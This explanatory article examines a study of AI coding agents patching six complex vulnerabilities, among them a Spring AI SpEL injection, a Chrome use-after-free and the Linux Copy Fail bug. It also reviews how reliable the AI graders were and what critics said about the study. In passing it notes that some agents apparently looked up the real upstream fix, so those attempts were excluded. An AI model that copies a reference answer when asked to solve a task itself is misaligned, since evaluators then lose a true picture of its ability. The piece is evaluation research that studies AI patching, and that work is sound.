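Two other reports were misleading about how often the patches introduced new vulnerabilities. Underhill made the rate seem too low by writing that 2.2 percent of the patches introduced a new exploit path, which is only the S5 share and omits the 2.3 percent in S4. CyberScoop made it seem too high by calling 1Password's result similar to one from Veracode, a company that checks software for security flaws. In Veracode's tests, models introduced a common type of vulnerability 44 percent of the time, but those tests measured the security of code that models write, and the corresponding figure in the patching study is 4.5 percent. Unlike the other reports, CyberScoop noted that neither company had tested newer models such as Mythos or GPT-5.6-Sol.

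1Password contributed to the confusion over complexity. flyingpenguin noted that 1Password's August blog post had the word "complex" in the first paragraph but not in the title or the caption of the main chart. The research team's page still gives the 54 percent as a figure for "AI-generated patches", with no mention of complexity. The company has changed the titles of the blog post and the paper to specify "complex, novel vulnerabilities". 山下's article of 2 December cites the paper by its new title, but the article's headline still omits the restriction to complex vulnerabilities.

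## How the patches failed

Some patches blocked the attack but left the dangerous code in place, and others closed only one of several routes to it. Some replaced an old memory error with a new one or broke ordinary features. A single patch could fail in several of these ways. The clearest examples come from Spring AI, Chrome and Linux.

### Fragile fixes in Spring AI

1Password reports that more than a third of the patches graded S1 or S2 were fragile, and Underhill gives the share as 37.5 percent. Clean fixes were nearly as likely to be fragile as behaviour-changing ones. Underhill's figure, combined with the 17 percent of all patches that 1Password counts as robust, implies rates of roughly 35 percent for clean fixes and 41 percent for behaviour-changing ones.

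Spring AI can store documents with labels attached, such as a country or a year, and use a filter to narrow a search. *Vector Databases*, in Spring's documentation, gives the example `country == 'UK' && year >= 2020 && isActive == true`. Here `country`, `year` and `isActive` are keys, and `'UK'`, `2020` and `true` are values.

The vulnerability was in SimpleVectorStore, which keeps the documents in memory. The store translated each filter into a line of Spring Expression Language (SpEL), a small programming language, and evaluated that line against every document. For example, the key `year` became `#metadata['year']`.

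Cantina, the security company whose AI tool found the flaw, describes its cause in *SpEL injection in Spring AI explained*. The translator escaped apostrophes and backslashes in values, marking them so the evaluator would treat them as ordinary text. It didn't escape them in keys, although a key could be almost any text in double quotes. An apostrophe in a key therefore ended the quoted name early, and the evaluator treated what followed as code. Because the evaluator ran without restrictions, that code could do nearly anything the Java program could. According to Spring's official advisory, *SpEL Injection via Unescaped Filter Key in SimpleVectorStore* (2026), the flaw affects only applications that let users supply a filter key.

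Both models often escaped selected characters. This is a defensible repair, since Spring AI already did the same for values, and it closes the known path if the escaping is complete. But the program then stays safe only as long as every piece of user text goes through the escaping function, in this version and all later ones. The original vulnerability arose because the code that handled keys didn't call that function, which already existed.

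1Password describes a restricted evaluator as the correct fix, but the maintainers went further. Their commit (a recorded change to the code), ba9220b, deleted the translation into SpEL. The new code goes through the filter piece by piece and looks up each key directly in the document's labels, so it no longer builds a line of code that an attacker could add to. Cantina argues that a restricted evaluator would only have reduced the harm.

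An advisory that Spring (2026) published on 20 August, two weeks after the study came out, supports that argument. It describes a way around the restricted evaluator's safeguards. The bypass affects only applications where SpEL's compiler has been turned on, and Spring rates its severity as medium. A restricted evaluator is still much safer than an unrestricted one behind an escaping function, but removing the evaluator avoids the problems of both.

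Rerunning the proof of concept would not distinguish these repairs, because all of them stop it. A better test would give SimpleVectorStore many keys containing odd punctuation and check that it always treats them as names. This would expose incomplete escaping, but complete escaping would pass because it handles every key correctly, even though it is fragile. Detecting that fragility requires inspecting the code's structure, for example with an automated check that fails if the filter code still calls the SpEL evaluator.

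### Missed parallel paths

Underhill reports that the models often showed "tunnel vision", fixing the path in the proof of concept but leaving similar vulnerable code elsewhere in the application unchanged. Mierczuk and colleagues likewise report that the models often addressed only some of the vulnerable paths. flyingpenguin accepts this finding because it comes from reading the patches and doesn't depend on the AI graders.

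This probably explains much of S3, the half of all patches that left the vulnerability open. Trail of Bits found that 86 percent of patches written under good conditions blocked the supplied exploit, so many of the failed patches must have closed the demonstrated path and missed another. The researchers' instruction to stop once the proof of concept no longer worked presumably made this more common.

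People miss parallel code too, as Spring AI's maintainers did. The library can also store documents in outside databases such as Pinecone, Weaviate and Elasticsearch, and it has a separate translator for each database's query language. After the maintainers fixed SimpleVectorStore in versions 1.0.5 and 1.1.4, several of these translators still didn't escape keys and values properly. According to Corgea's *Spring AI has a VectorStore FilterExpression Converter injection*, this let an attacker alter a database query, and the maintainers fixed it in 1.0.6 and 1.1.5. Sonatype's *CVE-2026-40967*, another entry for the same vulnerability, lists `doKey` among the affected methods in the translators for all three databases. The method that caused the SimpleVectorStore flaw is also called `doKey`.

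Strictly speaking, these were a separate vulnerability with its own CVE number, and altering a search is less serious than running code. But a developer who had understood the first mistake would have had good reason to look for it in the neighbouring files. Listing every `doKey` method in the project would have shown where to check, and the developer could then have tested each one with the same awkward keys.

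Agents also missed paths in *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (May 2026), a separate study of programs that pass a language model's output to dangerous operations. LlamaIndex, for example, executed database commands that a model had written, and one type of command let attackers create files wherever they wanted. ChuanhuChatGPT had turned off the removal of dangerous HTML in the chat window that displayed the model's output.

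The agents' patches for these programs checked for particular keywords in the database commands or cleaned the HTML on one message path. The 1Password researchers saw something similar, although the software and vulnerabilities were different. The most common failure, accounting for 27.1 to 44.4 percent of failed cases, was a patch that kept the program's features working but failed a security test.

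### A memory error moved in Chrome

The Chrome vulnerability was a use-after-free, meaning the browser kept using a piece of memory after releasing it. An attacker who can influence what the browser stores there next can sometimes take control of the browser.

Tenable's *CVE-2026-8512* (2026) places the flaw in the browser's FileSystem component, in versions before 148.0.7778.168. CVEFeed's *CVE-2026-8512* marks the link to Chromium's bug report as needing permission and advises users only to update. The advisories therefore don't show how the upstream fix works, though the researchers had that fix as their reference.

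According to flyingpenguin, which cites the paper, many of the models' patches used the correct overall design, but between 38.5 and 41.9 percent of these moved the use-after-free into a callback instead of removing it. The graders scored many of them as clean.

A callback is a function that one part of a program gives to another to run later, for instance when the user has finished choosing a file. If the user closes the web page while the file window is open, the browser might release the page's objects. If the callback kept the address of one of those objects, it will use released memory when it runs.

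An older Chromium change, *Use a weak pointer in Mac file chooser completion handler*, shows the usual protection, though it isn't the fix for CVE-2026-8512. It gives such a callback a weak pointer, an address that becomes empty once the object is gone, so that the callback can check it before doing anything. The developers noted that the code was already safe and that the change was a precaution in case the behaviour of macOS's file window changed. A patch that moved work into a callback without this or some equivalent protection would have the defect that flyingpenguin describes.

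This kind of patch can look convincing to a reviewer because the function that originally misused the memory no longer does. An ordinary test would pass too, since the page normally stays open while the user chooses a file. To expose the error, a test has to destroy the object after the browser schedules the callback but before the callback runs. The test should also use a memory checker, which reports any use of memory that the program has released or never reserved. Without one, the error may go unnoticed because the callback can read whatever is now at the old address and appear to work.

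### One page too many in Linux

Copy Fail came from an optimization in how the Linux kernel decrypts data. Ordinary programs can ask the kernel to encrypt or decrypt data, supplying the input and some memory for the output. To save work when decrypting, the kernel operated "in place", using the same memory for both. It copied most of the input into the output memory. For the authentication tag, a short value that shows whether anyone has altered the data, it instead linked the input's own pages (blocks of memory) onto the end of the output.

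Pages that the kernel should only have read were therefore on a list of pages it could write to, so decryption could change the in-memory copy of someone else's file.

The first fix, commit a664bf3d, stopped the kernel from working in place. It kept the input and output on separate lists and copied only the associated data, the part of a message that is authenticated but not encrypted. According to the full text of the patch, copied for Ubuntu's kernel in Pellizzer (2026), in *[SRU][Q][PATCH 1/5] crypto*, working in place had no benefit because the input and output came from different places in memory. The patch added 34 lines and removed 126 across four files.

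It also exposed an off-by-one error, a mistake in which a program counts or repeats something one time too many or too few. The new code relied on a function that moves pages from the waiting input to a new list. Before calling it, the kernel counts how many pages it needs and reserves a list of that length. In simplified form, the function did this:

```
for each page of waiting input:
    n = bytes still needed from this page
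    if there is a new list:
        add the page to the new list
```

The function could reach a page after it had all the bytes it needed. *n* was then zero, but the function still added the page, beyond the end of the list. Commit 31d00156 corrected this by adding a page only if there is a new list and *n* is not zero.

Herbert Xu wrote both fixes. Xu (2026), in *[PATCH] crypto*, called the error "an old bug exposed by a recent change" and traced it to the commit that first made the function move pages. A comparison of the code before and after the first fix shows that the fix removed an option to skip bytes at the start of the input, which the kernel no longer needed, and with it a condition that had been preventing the overflow by accident. The condition left out any page where the number of bytes still to skip was at least *n*. When *n* was zero, that was always true, so before the fix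 the function never added the extra page.

So the faulty loop was older than the Copy Fail fix, but the fix made it dangerous. Likewise, an AI patch that makes harmless code unsafe causes a regression, even if the AI didn't write the original mistake.

According to flyingpenguin, again citing the paper, 129 of 400 patches by GPT-5.5 and 119 of 383 by Opus 4.8 had the same off-by-one error, or 32 percent overall (248 of 783). Each model made 540 attempts on Copy Fail, so these counts leave some out, probably including those excluded because the model looked for the real fix. The researchers found the errors by comparing each rewritten function with the corrected upstream version, so anyone can repeat the count on the published patches. The AI graders missed most of the errors.

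The two models' rates are almost the same, 32 and 31 percent, which suggests that the task is the main cause. Giving the input and output separate lists is a sensible way to repair Copy Fail, and it makes the option to skip bytes unnecessary. An agent that tidies up the function by removing that option can easily lose the accidental protection, as Xu did.

The security company Mondoo also lists the error as a vulnerability by itself, with a severity of 7.8, the same as Copy Fail. Linux distributors treated both changes as parts of a longer repair. Ubuntu's series of five patches ends with the correction, in *[SRU][Q][PATCH 5/5] crypto* (2026). AlmaLinux's *Update CVE-2026-31431 patch to include more upstream commits* combines nine fixes and one earlier change that they depend on. Applying a664bf3d alone would have stopped Copy Fail but left the system with the off-by-one error.

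An automated test caught the error. The report, syzbot (2026), in *[syzbot] [crypto?] KASAN*, came from a system that tests the Linux kernel with a fuzzer, a program that generates many unusual inputs to see whether any cause a fault. On 3 April, a memory checker in the kernel detected an eight-byte read just past the end of a 32-byte block. Xu posted the correction about eight hours later.

The fault appeared in the kernel's interface for plain encryption, while Copy Fail was in the interface for authenticated encryption. Both interfaces use the function that moves pages. A developer who reran the Copy Fail exploit and then checked that authenticated decryption still worked could have missed the fault. After changing a shared function, developers also need to test the other code that calls it.

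### Changed behaviour

A fifth of the patches closed the vulnerability but wrongly changed the code's behavior in other ways, for example by rejecting valid input, parsing expressions differently or replacing an allowlist with a denylist. 1Password doesn't link these examples to particular vulnerabilities, so the illustrations below are invented.

Suppose a company stores its documents in Spring AI under the key `author's country`. A patch that rejects every key containing an apostrophe would stop the attack, but searches by that key would fail with an error. A patch that deletes apostrophes might do more damage, because the program would search for `authors country` and return an empty result. Users would soon complain about an error, but they might take an empty result to mean that no such documents exist.

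A change in parsing, the way a program works out the structure of an expression, can be harder still to notice. In the filter `country == 'UK' && year >= 2020 || isActive == true`, `&&` means "and" and `||` means "or". The filter normally accepts any active document, whatever its country. If a patch made the program evaluate the "or" first, the filter would accept only British documents, while most other filters would work as before. Some applications use filters to keep one customer from seeing another's documents, so a mistake of this kind could expose private data.

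Replacing an allowlist with a denylist also weakens security. For example, a program may be allowed to connect only to three named servers. If a patch replaces that list with a list of servers known to be dangerous, every test still passes because the three permitted servers work and the dangerous ones are blocked. But the program can now connect to any server that isn't on the new list. The study counts a patch like this as S2 if it closes all the known exploit paths, although it has much the same weakness as a fragile fix.

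Maintainers sometimes change behaviour on purpose as part of a repair. According to Cantina, the Spring AI maintainers accompanied their main fix with a change to how the library parses keys in quotation marks, so that the translators for other databases would receive the plain name. Different parsing therefore doesn't prove that an AI patch is wrong. A reviewer also has to know what the project intends, which may not be clear from the code or the existing tests.

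*Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* also found that the main difficulty was repairing the flaw while preserving the program's features. In its analysis of failures, an average of 72.3 percent of patches passed either the security tests or the functional tests but not both. A team that runs only one kind of test would accept many of these patches.

Differential testing can find unwanted changes by running two versions of a program on the same inputs and comparing what they do. Meta (2025) combines it with fuzzing in AutoPatchBench, a benchmark that compares AI patches to C and C++ programs with verified human fixes. For Spring AI, a tester could run thousands of legitimate filters through both an AI-patched version and the maintainers' version and look for any that return different documents.

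A developer fixing a new vulnerability has no human fix to compare a patch with. The unpatched program can partly substitute for one, since a good patch should rarely change the result for harmless input. But a patch that behaves like a human fix can still be unsafe. An AI patch for Copy Fail that contains the off-by-one error could behave exactly like a664bf3d, in which case comparing the two would not reveal the error. The memory checker found it because it tests each memory access directly, without needing a human fix for reference.

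## How reliable were the AI graders?

Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 graded the patches as well as writing them, so the study's main percentages depend on how accurately the two models graded. Mierczuk and colleagues checked part of the grading by hand. The models were fairly reliable at judging whether a patch had closed the original vulnerability, but much less reliable at judging whether it had caused new problems.

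### Agreement with human reviewers

The researchers graded a sample of patches themselves and compared their verdicts with those of the model that had written each patch. Trail of Bits' *1Password's AI patching benchmark is misleading* (2026) repeats the agreement rates from the paper:

| Question | Model and human agreed |
|---|---|
| Which of the five outcomes applies? | 65.9% |
| Did the patch fix the original bug? | 87.7% |
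| Did the patch introduce new bugs? | 70.5% |

An AI grader and a person agree on the outcome only if they agree on every judgment that determines it. Suppose a grader misses that a patch to the invented website now rejects `server-2.example.com`. It will label the patch a clean fix (S1), while a careful person will label it a behaviour-changing fix (S2), even though both agree that the patch closed the original vulnerability.

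Luck also helps more when there are fewer answers to choose from. Two graders who ignored the patches and handed out the five outcomes at random, in the proportions that the study reported, would agree about 35 percent of the time. On whether the patch fixed the original bug, they would agree about 50 percent of the time. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, allows for this by calculating how far two graders got from chance (0) towards perfect agreement (1):

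Five outcomes: (65.9 − 35.2) ÷ (100 − 35.2) ≈ 0.47

Original bug fixed: (87.7 − 50.1) ÷ (100 − 50.1) ≈ 0.75

So the yes-or-no question was easier even after allowing for luck, at least if the sample had roughly the same mix of outcomes as the full set. This makes sense because graders can use the vulnerability description and the upstream fix to locate the original flaw. They have no such guide to a new flaw, which could be anywhere the patch affects.

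The 70.5 percent agreement on "new bugs" is worse than it looks. If the term means new vulnerabilities, the graders reported them in only 4.5 percent of all patches. At that rate, people must have found new vulnerabilities in at least a quarter of the sample to disagree with the graders in 29.5 percent of cases. Either the sample contained unusually many bad patches, or "new bugs" also covers broken features. If it does cover broken features, kappa is only about 0.2, so the graders did little better than chance.

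Trail of Bits does not say how many patches people reviewed, and neither does 1Password in its blog post. The margin of error on the 65.9 percent would be about nine percentage points in each direction for 100 patches and about four for 500. The researchers sent disagreements between the two models to human reviewers. If many of the sampled patches came from those disagreements, the graders probably did better on the rest.

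Agreement rates alone can't show whether the model or the person was right, so some of the mistakes may also have been the reviewers' own. One way to check how strict human reviewers are is to give them patches that a project has already accepted. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, did this by including the original human solutions when it asked software maintainers to review AI patches.

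### Disagreement between the two models

The two models gave different outcomes to 36.8 percent of the patches they both graded, according to Trail of Bits. Only one outcome can be right for a given patch, so at least one model was wrong each time they disagreed. Even if they were right whenever they agreed, at least 18.4 percent of all the individual grades must be wrong. This minimum doesn't depend on the human reviewers or on how the researchers chose their sample.

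The totals can be about right even if some grades are wrong, because mistakes in opposite directions can largely cancel out over thousands of patches. For example, if Opus 4.8 graded patches 1 to 30 out of 100 as clean and GPT-5.5 graded patches 11 to 40 as clean, their grades would differ on 20 patches, but both clean-fix rates would be 30 percent.

But averaging the grades doesn't help when both models overlook the same defect.

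### Defects that the graders missed

This happened with the Linux vulnerability, Copy Fail, where 248 patches repeated the off-by-one error in the maintainers' first fix. flyingpenguin gives the paper's figures for how many of them the graders caught:

| Model that wrote the patch | Patches with the error | Caught by the grader |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 129 | 14 (11%) |
| Opus 4.8 | 119 | 10 (8%) |
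| Total | 248 | 24 (10%) |

The main reason was probably that the researchers gave the graders the first upstream fix, without the later correction, so a patch that repeated its error matched the reference. The graders still flagged 24 such patches, and nobody has tested how many they would have flagged if given the corrected fix.

The researchers could have avoided this, because Herbert Xu posted the correction in early April, more than six weeks before the study began. Anyone who uses an upstream fix as a reference should check whether the maintainers have since changed it.

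In Chrome, the graders passed many patches that had moved the use-after-free into a callback. Trail of Bits and flyingpenguin both report this, but neither gives the exact number. Neither reports a fault in the Chrome reference, so a faulty reference may not explain the graders' mistakes. These patches used the correct overall design, and the graders may have accepted them because they resembled the upstream fix.

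The models made 1,080 attempts on Chrome. Even if every attempt had used that design and the defect had occurred at the highest reported rate, 41.9 percent, at most about 450 patches would have had it.

### Valid changes that the graders penalised

The graders also made mistakes in the other direction. Trail of Bits found that they mistook an intended change in behaviour for a regression in 8 percent of their verdicts on ActiveMQ, the messaging software.

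On the invented website, for instance, an old test might check that visitors can type `-c 3 example.com` to send three pings. A good patch refuses names that begin with a hyphen, so the old test fails. A grader that takes the test as a description of what the program should do will mark the patch as behaviour-changing, although a maintainer would update the test.

Trail of Bits argues that the grading errors, together with the choice of vulnerabilities and the misleading prompts, leave the headline without a credible basis. But most of the known grading errors made the patches look better than they were. A rough calculation shows how far each kind could move the clean-fix rate of 26.0 percent:

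| Known error | Largest possible effect on the clean-fix rate |
|---|---|
| ActiveMQ: intended changes penalised | Up 1.3 points |
| Linux: off-by-one errors missed | Down 3.7 points |
| Chrome: moved use-after-free missed | Down 7.4 points |

The ActiveMQ figure is 8 percent of one-sixth of the patches, on the assumption that every penalised patch was otherwise clean. The Linux and Chrome figures are based on the assumption that the graders called every affected patch clean. That assumption is certainly too pessimistic for Chrome, where the graders passed many of the affected patches but not necessarily all.

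The clean-fix rate would be about 15 percent if all the Linux and Chrome cases counted against the models and none of the ActiveMQ cases counted in their favour, and about 27 percent in the opposite case. There may be other errors, since neither Trail of Bits nor flyingpenguin gives a similar count for Spring AI, Exim or Gemini CLI.

Replacing AI graders with software tests wouldn't prevent valid fixes from being penalized. *I Tested Whether AI Can Fix Security Vulnerabilities. Well, It's Complicated* (giovannigatti, 2026) evaluated five models and found that five of its security tests rejected valid fixes. Correcting those tests raised each model's success rate by three to seven points but left the ranking unchanged. OpenAI explains that developers often write a test to confirm one particular change, so the test can reject a different solution that works equally well.

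Tests can also be too lenient. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* that a patch can stop a program from crashing without fixing the bug, and that benchmark scores often don't reflect the difference.

### Correcting the rate of new vulnerabilities

The missed Linux errors matter most for the share of patches that introduced a new vulnerability. The published rate is 4.5 percent, or about 274 of the 6,080 patches. It includes the 24 Linux patches that the graders caught but leaves out the other 224. Adding those gives a rate almost twice as high:

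274 + 224 = 498

498 ÷ 6,080 ≈ 8.2%

This is an approximation because the published rate averages two graders, so a patch flagged by only one of them counts as half. If only one grader flagged each of the 24, they would account for 12 of the 274, and the corrected rate would be 8.4 percent, which is still roughly 8 percent.

Even the corrected rate is a poor guide to how often AI patches create new vulnerabilities in general, because half of the 498 patches make the same mistake in the same program. It also leaves out any new vulnerabilities that the graders missed in the other five programs. Finding those would require comparing the patches for each vulnerability with a corrected fix, as the researchers did for Linux.

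The same correction affects the headline failure rate, because a patch that closes Copy Fail but contains the off-by-one error belongs in S4. If the graders put all 224 missed patches in S1 or S2, moving them to S4 would raise the share of patches that left the vulnerability open, added a new one, or both from 53.9 to 57.6 percent.

According to flyingpenguin, the researchers state in the paper that the Linux error is almost entirely absent from the reported rate. They left the rate uncorrected, and 山下's December article on the revised edition still gives 4.5 percent. 1Password's revised blog post omits both the missed Linux errors and the agreement rates, so people who read only the post can't tell how uncertain the grades are.

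Hussain found other mistakes in the August paper, including an arithmetic error in which 2.8 became "roughly 4". Anyone can correct such errors from the published data, but correcting the grades is much harder because someone has to work out what each patch does.

### Which findings survive

The finding that about half of the patches left the original vulnerability open holds up well. Suppose the graders were wrong 12.3 percent of the time on this question, as the human review suggests, and were equally likely to be wrong about good and bad patches. If *p* is the true share of patches that left the vulnerability open, the graders would report

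0.877*p* + 0.123(1 − *p*) = 0.515

which gives *p* ≈ 0.52, almost exactly the published 51.5 percent. The errors cancel out because there are about as many good patches to misjudge as bad ones. If every error had gone in the same direction, the true share would be somewhere between 39 and 64 percent. (The 87.7 percent agreement rate is for models grading their own patches, while the published share also includes the other model's grades, so these limits are approximate.)

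The clean-fix rate is less certain, because it also depends on judgements about new vulnerabilities and changed behaviour. The 26.0 percent figure could be off by more than a few percentage points, but it is fairly safe to conclude that most patches were not clean. For half of them to have been clean, the graders would have had to wrongly reject nearly 1,500 patches, about a third of all those they rejected, without wrongly accepting any. Most of the known errors were patches the graders wrongly accepted.

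flyingpenguin is right that grading errors can't explain the harm done by wrong guidance. Random mistakes make two groups look more alike than they are, because some good patches in the better group count as bad and some bad patches in the worse group count as good. With the same 12.3 percent error rate, the reported gap of about 50 points between correct and wrong guidance would correspond to a true gap of about 66. The graders had no record of the conversation that produced a patch, so they couldn't have marked it down simply because its prompt was misleading.

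Smaller differences deserve more caution, such as the gap between clean-fix rates of 31 percent with correct guidance and 24.7 percent with no guidance. The finding that more than a third of the patches in S1 and S2 were fragile also deserves more caution, since the published agreement rates don't cover fragility. The new-vulnerability rate of 4.5 percent is too low.

A few results don't depend on the AI graders' verdicts, including the count of Linux errors, the missed parallel paths and the 86 percent of patches that stopped the supplied exploit under good conditions. Trail of Bits took the 86 percent figure from test results the researchers published with the study.

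The other 14 percent, or 433 of 3,067 patches, failed to stop even that attack, so they would not be working fixes however they were graded. The rest of the evidence that patches left vulnerabilities open comes mainly from the graders' judgement that an attacker could still get in some other way.

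## Is 26% a fair average?

Even if the graders had made no mistakes, 26 percent would be an average over conditions that the researchers chose. On 15 September, Trail of Bits argued that this choice makes the figure a misleading guide to ordinary patching work. The firm worried that security teams would accept the figure uncritically, avoid AI, and leave vulnerabilities unpatched that AI could have helped them fix. That may already have begun. According to flyingpenguin, five days after the study came out, security analyst Adrian Sanabria cited it when he advised against AI patching.

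Trail of Bits objected to the choice of vulnerabilities, two of the nine prompts, the mode that prevented agents from running code, and the effort settings. It also objected that the agents' instructions didn't match the grading. The published figures are detailed enough to estimate how much some of these factors could have changed the average.

### Six difficult vulnerabilities

Clean-fix rates ranged from 3 to 60 percent across the six vulnerabilities, and each vulnerability makes up about a sixth of the average. If the researchers had replaced the easiest one with another as hard as the hardest, the average would have fallen by

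(60 − 3) ÷ 6 = 9.5 points

to 16.5 percent. The opposite swap would have raised it to 35.5 percent. Nothing about the models would have changed in either case.

The clean-fix rates of the other four vulnerabilities must have varied too. If they had all been the same, the standard error would have been about 7.6 points, but Trail of Bits calculated nine.

If each of the 6,080 patches were an independent test of AI patching in general, the standard error would be tiny:

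√(0.26 × 0.74 ÷ 6,080) ≈ 0.006, or 0.6 percentage points

But about a thousand of the patches try to fix each flaw, and whatever makes that flaw easy or hard to fix affects all of them. The study therefore measures precisely how hard these six flaws are to fix, but not how hard other flaws are.

A standard error of nine points is what one would expect from a single attempt at each of 24 randomly chosen vulnerabilities:

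0.26 × 0.74 ÷ 0.09² ≈ 24

The 6,080 patches are therefore about as useful for estimating how well AI fixes complicated vulnerabilities in general as 24 patches for 24 different vulnerabilities would be. They are far more useful for comparing prompts, because the study tested every prompt on the same six vulnerabilities.

The researchers could have estimated the average more precisely by spreading their 6,480 attempts over more vulnerabilities. A standard error of nine points with six vulnerabilities implies that the clean-fix rate for each one typically differs from the average by about 22 points (9 × √6). With 54 vulnerabilities and 120 attempts on each, the standard error would have been about three points (22 ÷ √54). But someone would have had to prepare all 54 specifications and check the upstream fixes. Hoodlet also told Bressers that the vulnerabilities had to be less than two months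 old, and there may not have been 54 that met this and the other conditions.

The experiment also included no simple vulnerabilities for comparison, so it can't show how much of the failure rate is due to complexity.

Mierczuk and colleagues did list complexity among their selection criteria and described the six vulnerabilities as "high-complexity" in the abstract. Trail of Bits agrees that difficult cases are useful for learning how patches fail, but objects to using them to estimate a general failure rate.

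The August paper did encourage that use. Its abstract ends with a warning that highly automated patching is more likely to do harm than to fix known vulnerabilities, and it doesn't limit the warning to complex ones. Readers who remembered the selection criteria could infer that limit, but many people read only abstracts.

### Two prompts with a wrong fix

Prompts that told agents to apply a wrong fix make up 22 percent of the data only because the researchers wrote two such prompts out of nine. With one or four, the average would have been different even if the models had behaved in exactly the same way. If prompts with a wrong fix produced clean fixes 7.4 percent of the time, as 山下 reports, and the others about 31 percent, the average depends on the mixture as follows:

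| Share of attempts with a wrong fix in the prompt | Average clean-fix rate |
|---|---|
| None | 31% |
| 22%, as in the study | 26% |
| 50% | 19% |

Developers sometimes misdiagnose a flaw, but the study didn't measure how often they pass the mistake on to an agent. Reporting misleading prompts separately, as Trail of Bits recommends, makes the results clearer and avoids having to guess that rate. But a developer who gives an agent wrong advice usually believes it is right, so they can't tell which result applies to them. Their overall chance of success still depends on how often they give wrong advice.

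Even so, the misleading prompts can't be the main reason the average is low, since 1Password reports a clean-fix rate of only 31 percent when the guidance was vetted and correct.

### Agents that couldn't run code

The mode without code execution could matter more, since it accounts for over a third of the data and most developers would let an agent at least compile its work. A team might sometimes ask for a patch on a machine that can't test it. For example, building Chrome takes hours on an ordinary computer, and the Chrome flaw in the study affected only macOS.

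Trail of Bits reanalysed the patches from agents that could run code and had no instruction to apply a wrong fix. Two modes and seven prompts give 3,360 such attempts:

2 modes × 7 prompts × 20 samples × 2 models × 6 vulnerabilities = 3,360

The firm excluded attempts in which the agent appeared to have consulted the upstream fix, which left 3,067 patches, about half of the study's total.

Trail of Bits didn't report how many of these 3,067 patches were clean fixes. The whole study produced only about 1,580 clean fixes, so even if all of them were in this group, the clean-fix rate would be about 52 percent.

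A closer estimate has to allow for clean fixes written under worse conditions. Some agents produced one despite a wrong fix in the prompt, between 7.4 and 15 percent of the time depending on which published figure is right. That accounts for 100 to 200 clean fixes. Agents that couldn't run code but had no wrong fix in the prompt wrote another 1,675 or so patches. The result depends on how often those were clean:

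| How often patches were clean when agents couldn't run code | Implied clean-fix rate when they could |
|---|---|
| Equally often | 29–31% |
| Half as often | 35–38% |
| Never | 45–48% |

Assuming running code didn't make patches worse, the clean-fix rate for these six vulnerabilities was between 29 and 48 percent under the conditions Trail of Bits considers reasonable. The top of that range is unlikely, because it would mean that no agent repaired a flaw cleanly just by reading the code.

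The 26 percent figure is therefore too low, perhaps by ten points or more, for a developer who lets an agent test its work and doesn't mislead it. Even then, most patches would not have been clean fixes. These estimates depend on the AI graders, whose known errors mostly favoured the models.

Trail of Bits could have replaced this range with an exact figure, because 1Password published the grades as well as the patches. Trail of Bits may have kept the range because it considers the grades unreliable.

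### Effort settings and the instruction to stop

Neither model ran at its highest effort setting, and nobody has repeated the experiment at higher ones. Mierczuk and colleagues found more similarities than differences between GPT-5.5 at medium effort and Opus 4.8 at high effort. This is weak evidence about whether effort matters, since a better model at a lower setting could match a worse one at a higher setting.

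*PatchBench* (2026), a separate benchmark, provides a little more evidence. It tested AI agents on vulnerabilities in C and C++ programs, with different limits on spending per task. With a higher limit, far fewer agents ran out of money, but the share of tasks they solved rose only modestly and soon levelled off. A spending limit isn't the same as an effort setting, so higher effort might still have helped more in the 1Password study.

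Developers may normally use the default settings, but a team facing a vulnerability rated 9.8 out of 10 has good reason to raise the effort setting. The study doesn't estimate how much that would help.

The instruction to stop once a patch defeated the proof of concept is harder to defend, because the graders also looked for other exploit paths. Some failures may therefore reflect that instruction rather than the agent's ability.

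This could have affected many patches, since half of all patches left the vulnerability open. To find out how many, someone would have to repeat the attempts with an instruction to look for related paths. Until then, the failure rate is better evidence of what happens when a developer accepts the first patch that stops the known attack. Some developers surely do work that way, and attackers can try the other paths.

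### Why 86 percent isn't a repair rate

Trail of Bits found that 2,634 of the 3,067 patches in its reanalysis, or 86 percent, blocked the supplied exploit. The firm presented this as evidence of "useful patching capability under reasonable working conditions", but acknowledged that blocking an exploit doesn't prove the repair is complete.

A high rate is unsurprising because the agents could run code, and those with a proof of concept had instructions to make it fail. The 86 percent mostly shows how often the agents achieved the goal they were given.

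A patch can pass this test and still be defective, like the semicolon filter on the invented website. The study's totals imply that at most about 1,580 of the 2,634 patches were clean fixes, so the graders found some other fault in at least 1,050, or 40 percent.

On average, 83.1 percent of the patches in *PatchBench* stopped the original crash, but agents solved only 45.3 percent of the same tasks. To solve a task, a patch also had to pass further security tests and keep the program's intended behaviour.

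How often an agent stopped the known attack was also a poor guide to how many tasks it solved. OpenHands, a coding agent that can use different language models, stopped the original crash 96.2 percent of the time with GPT-5 and 77.9 percent with Gemini 3.5 Flash, but it solved slightly more tasks with Gemini, 44.1 percent against 42.3 percent.

Wheeler calls the 86 percent "far too generous" for this reason, and notes that Trail of Bits' post makes the limitation clear. The figure also has a weakness that Trail of Bits criticised in 1Password's average, because it comes from the same six vulnerabilities. The firm gives no standard error for it and no rates for individual vulnerabilities.

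### 1Password's response

1Password revised its blog post and the paper on 26 October, and both titles now specify complex, novel vulnerabilities. In the post's first paragraph, 1Password now explains that the 26 percent comes from prompts of "mixed correctness" and gives the rates for correct and incorrect information. The main chart's caption adds that clean-fix rates varied considerably across the six vulnerabilities.

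These changes answer much of the complaint about presentation, although the main percentages are the same as in August.

1Password defended its conditions as realistic for developers, but it acknowledged feedback that they "may have limited what agentic patching tools could produce". It suggested studying next whether stronger checking of patches would change the results.

The company had also asked the AI companies whose models it tested for their views. Anthropic recommended checking patches by running them as well as reading them, and having experts in the software do the final review. This supports Trail of Bits' objection to the mode in which agents couldn't run anything, although Anthropic has an interest in how its model performs.

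The revised post doesn't explain why Hoodlet isn't an author of the updates. He shouldn't get credit or blame for the new wording, even though 山下's December article cites him as an author of the revised edition.

### Criticism of the scholarship and motives

Security researcher Suha Sabi Hussain objected instead that the paper looked like rigorous research but didn't meet its standards. She counted only 19 sources, mostly corporate blog posts, plus an XKCD comic. The researchers had still claimed there was very little earlier work in this area. For comparison, she noted that the *PatchBench* paper has 73 citations.

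The researchers couldn't have cited *PatchBench*, which came out a month after their paper. But they left out Meta's AutoPatchBench from 2025 and a paper about common pitfalls in security research on language models. Hussain argued they had fallen into some of those pitfalls. She also found a factual error in what they wrote about Patch the Planet. They mentioned only Trail of Bits' engineers, but HackerOne and Calif had worked on it too.

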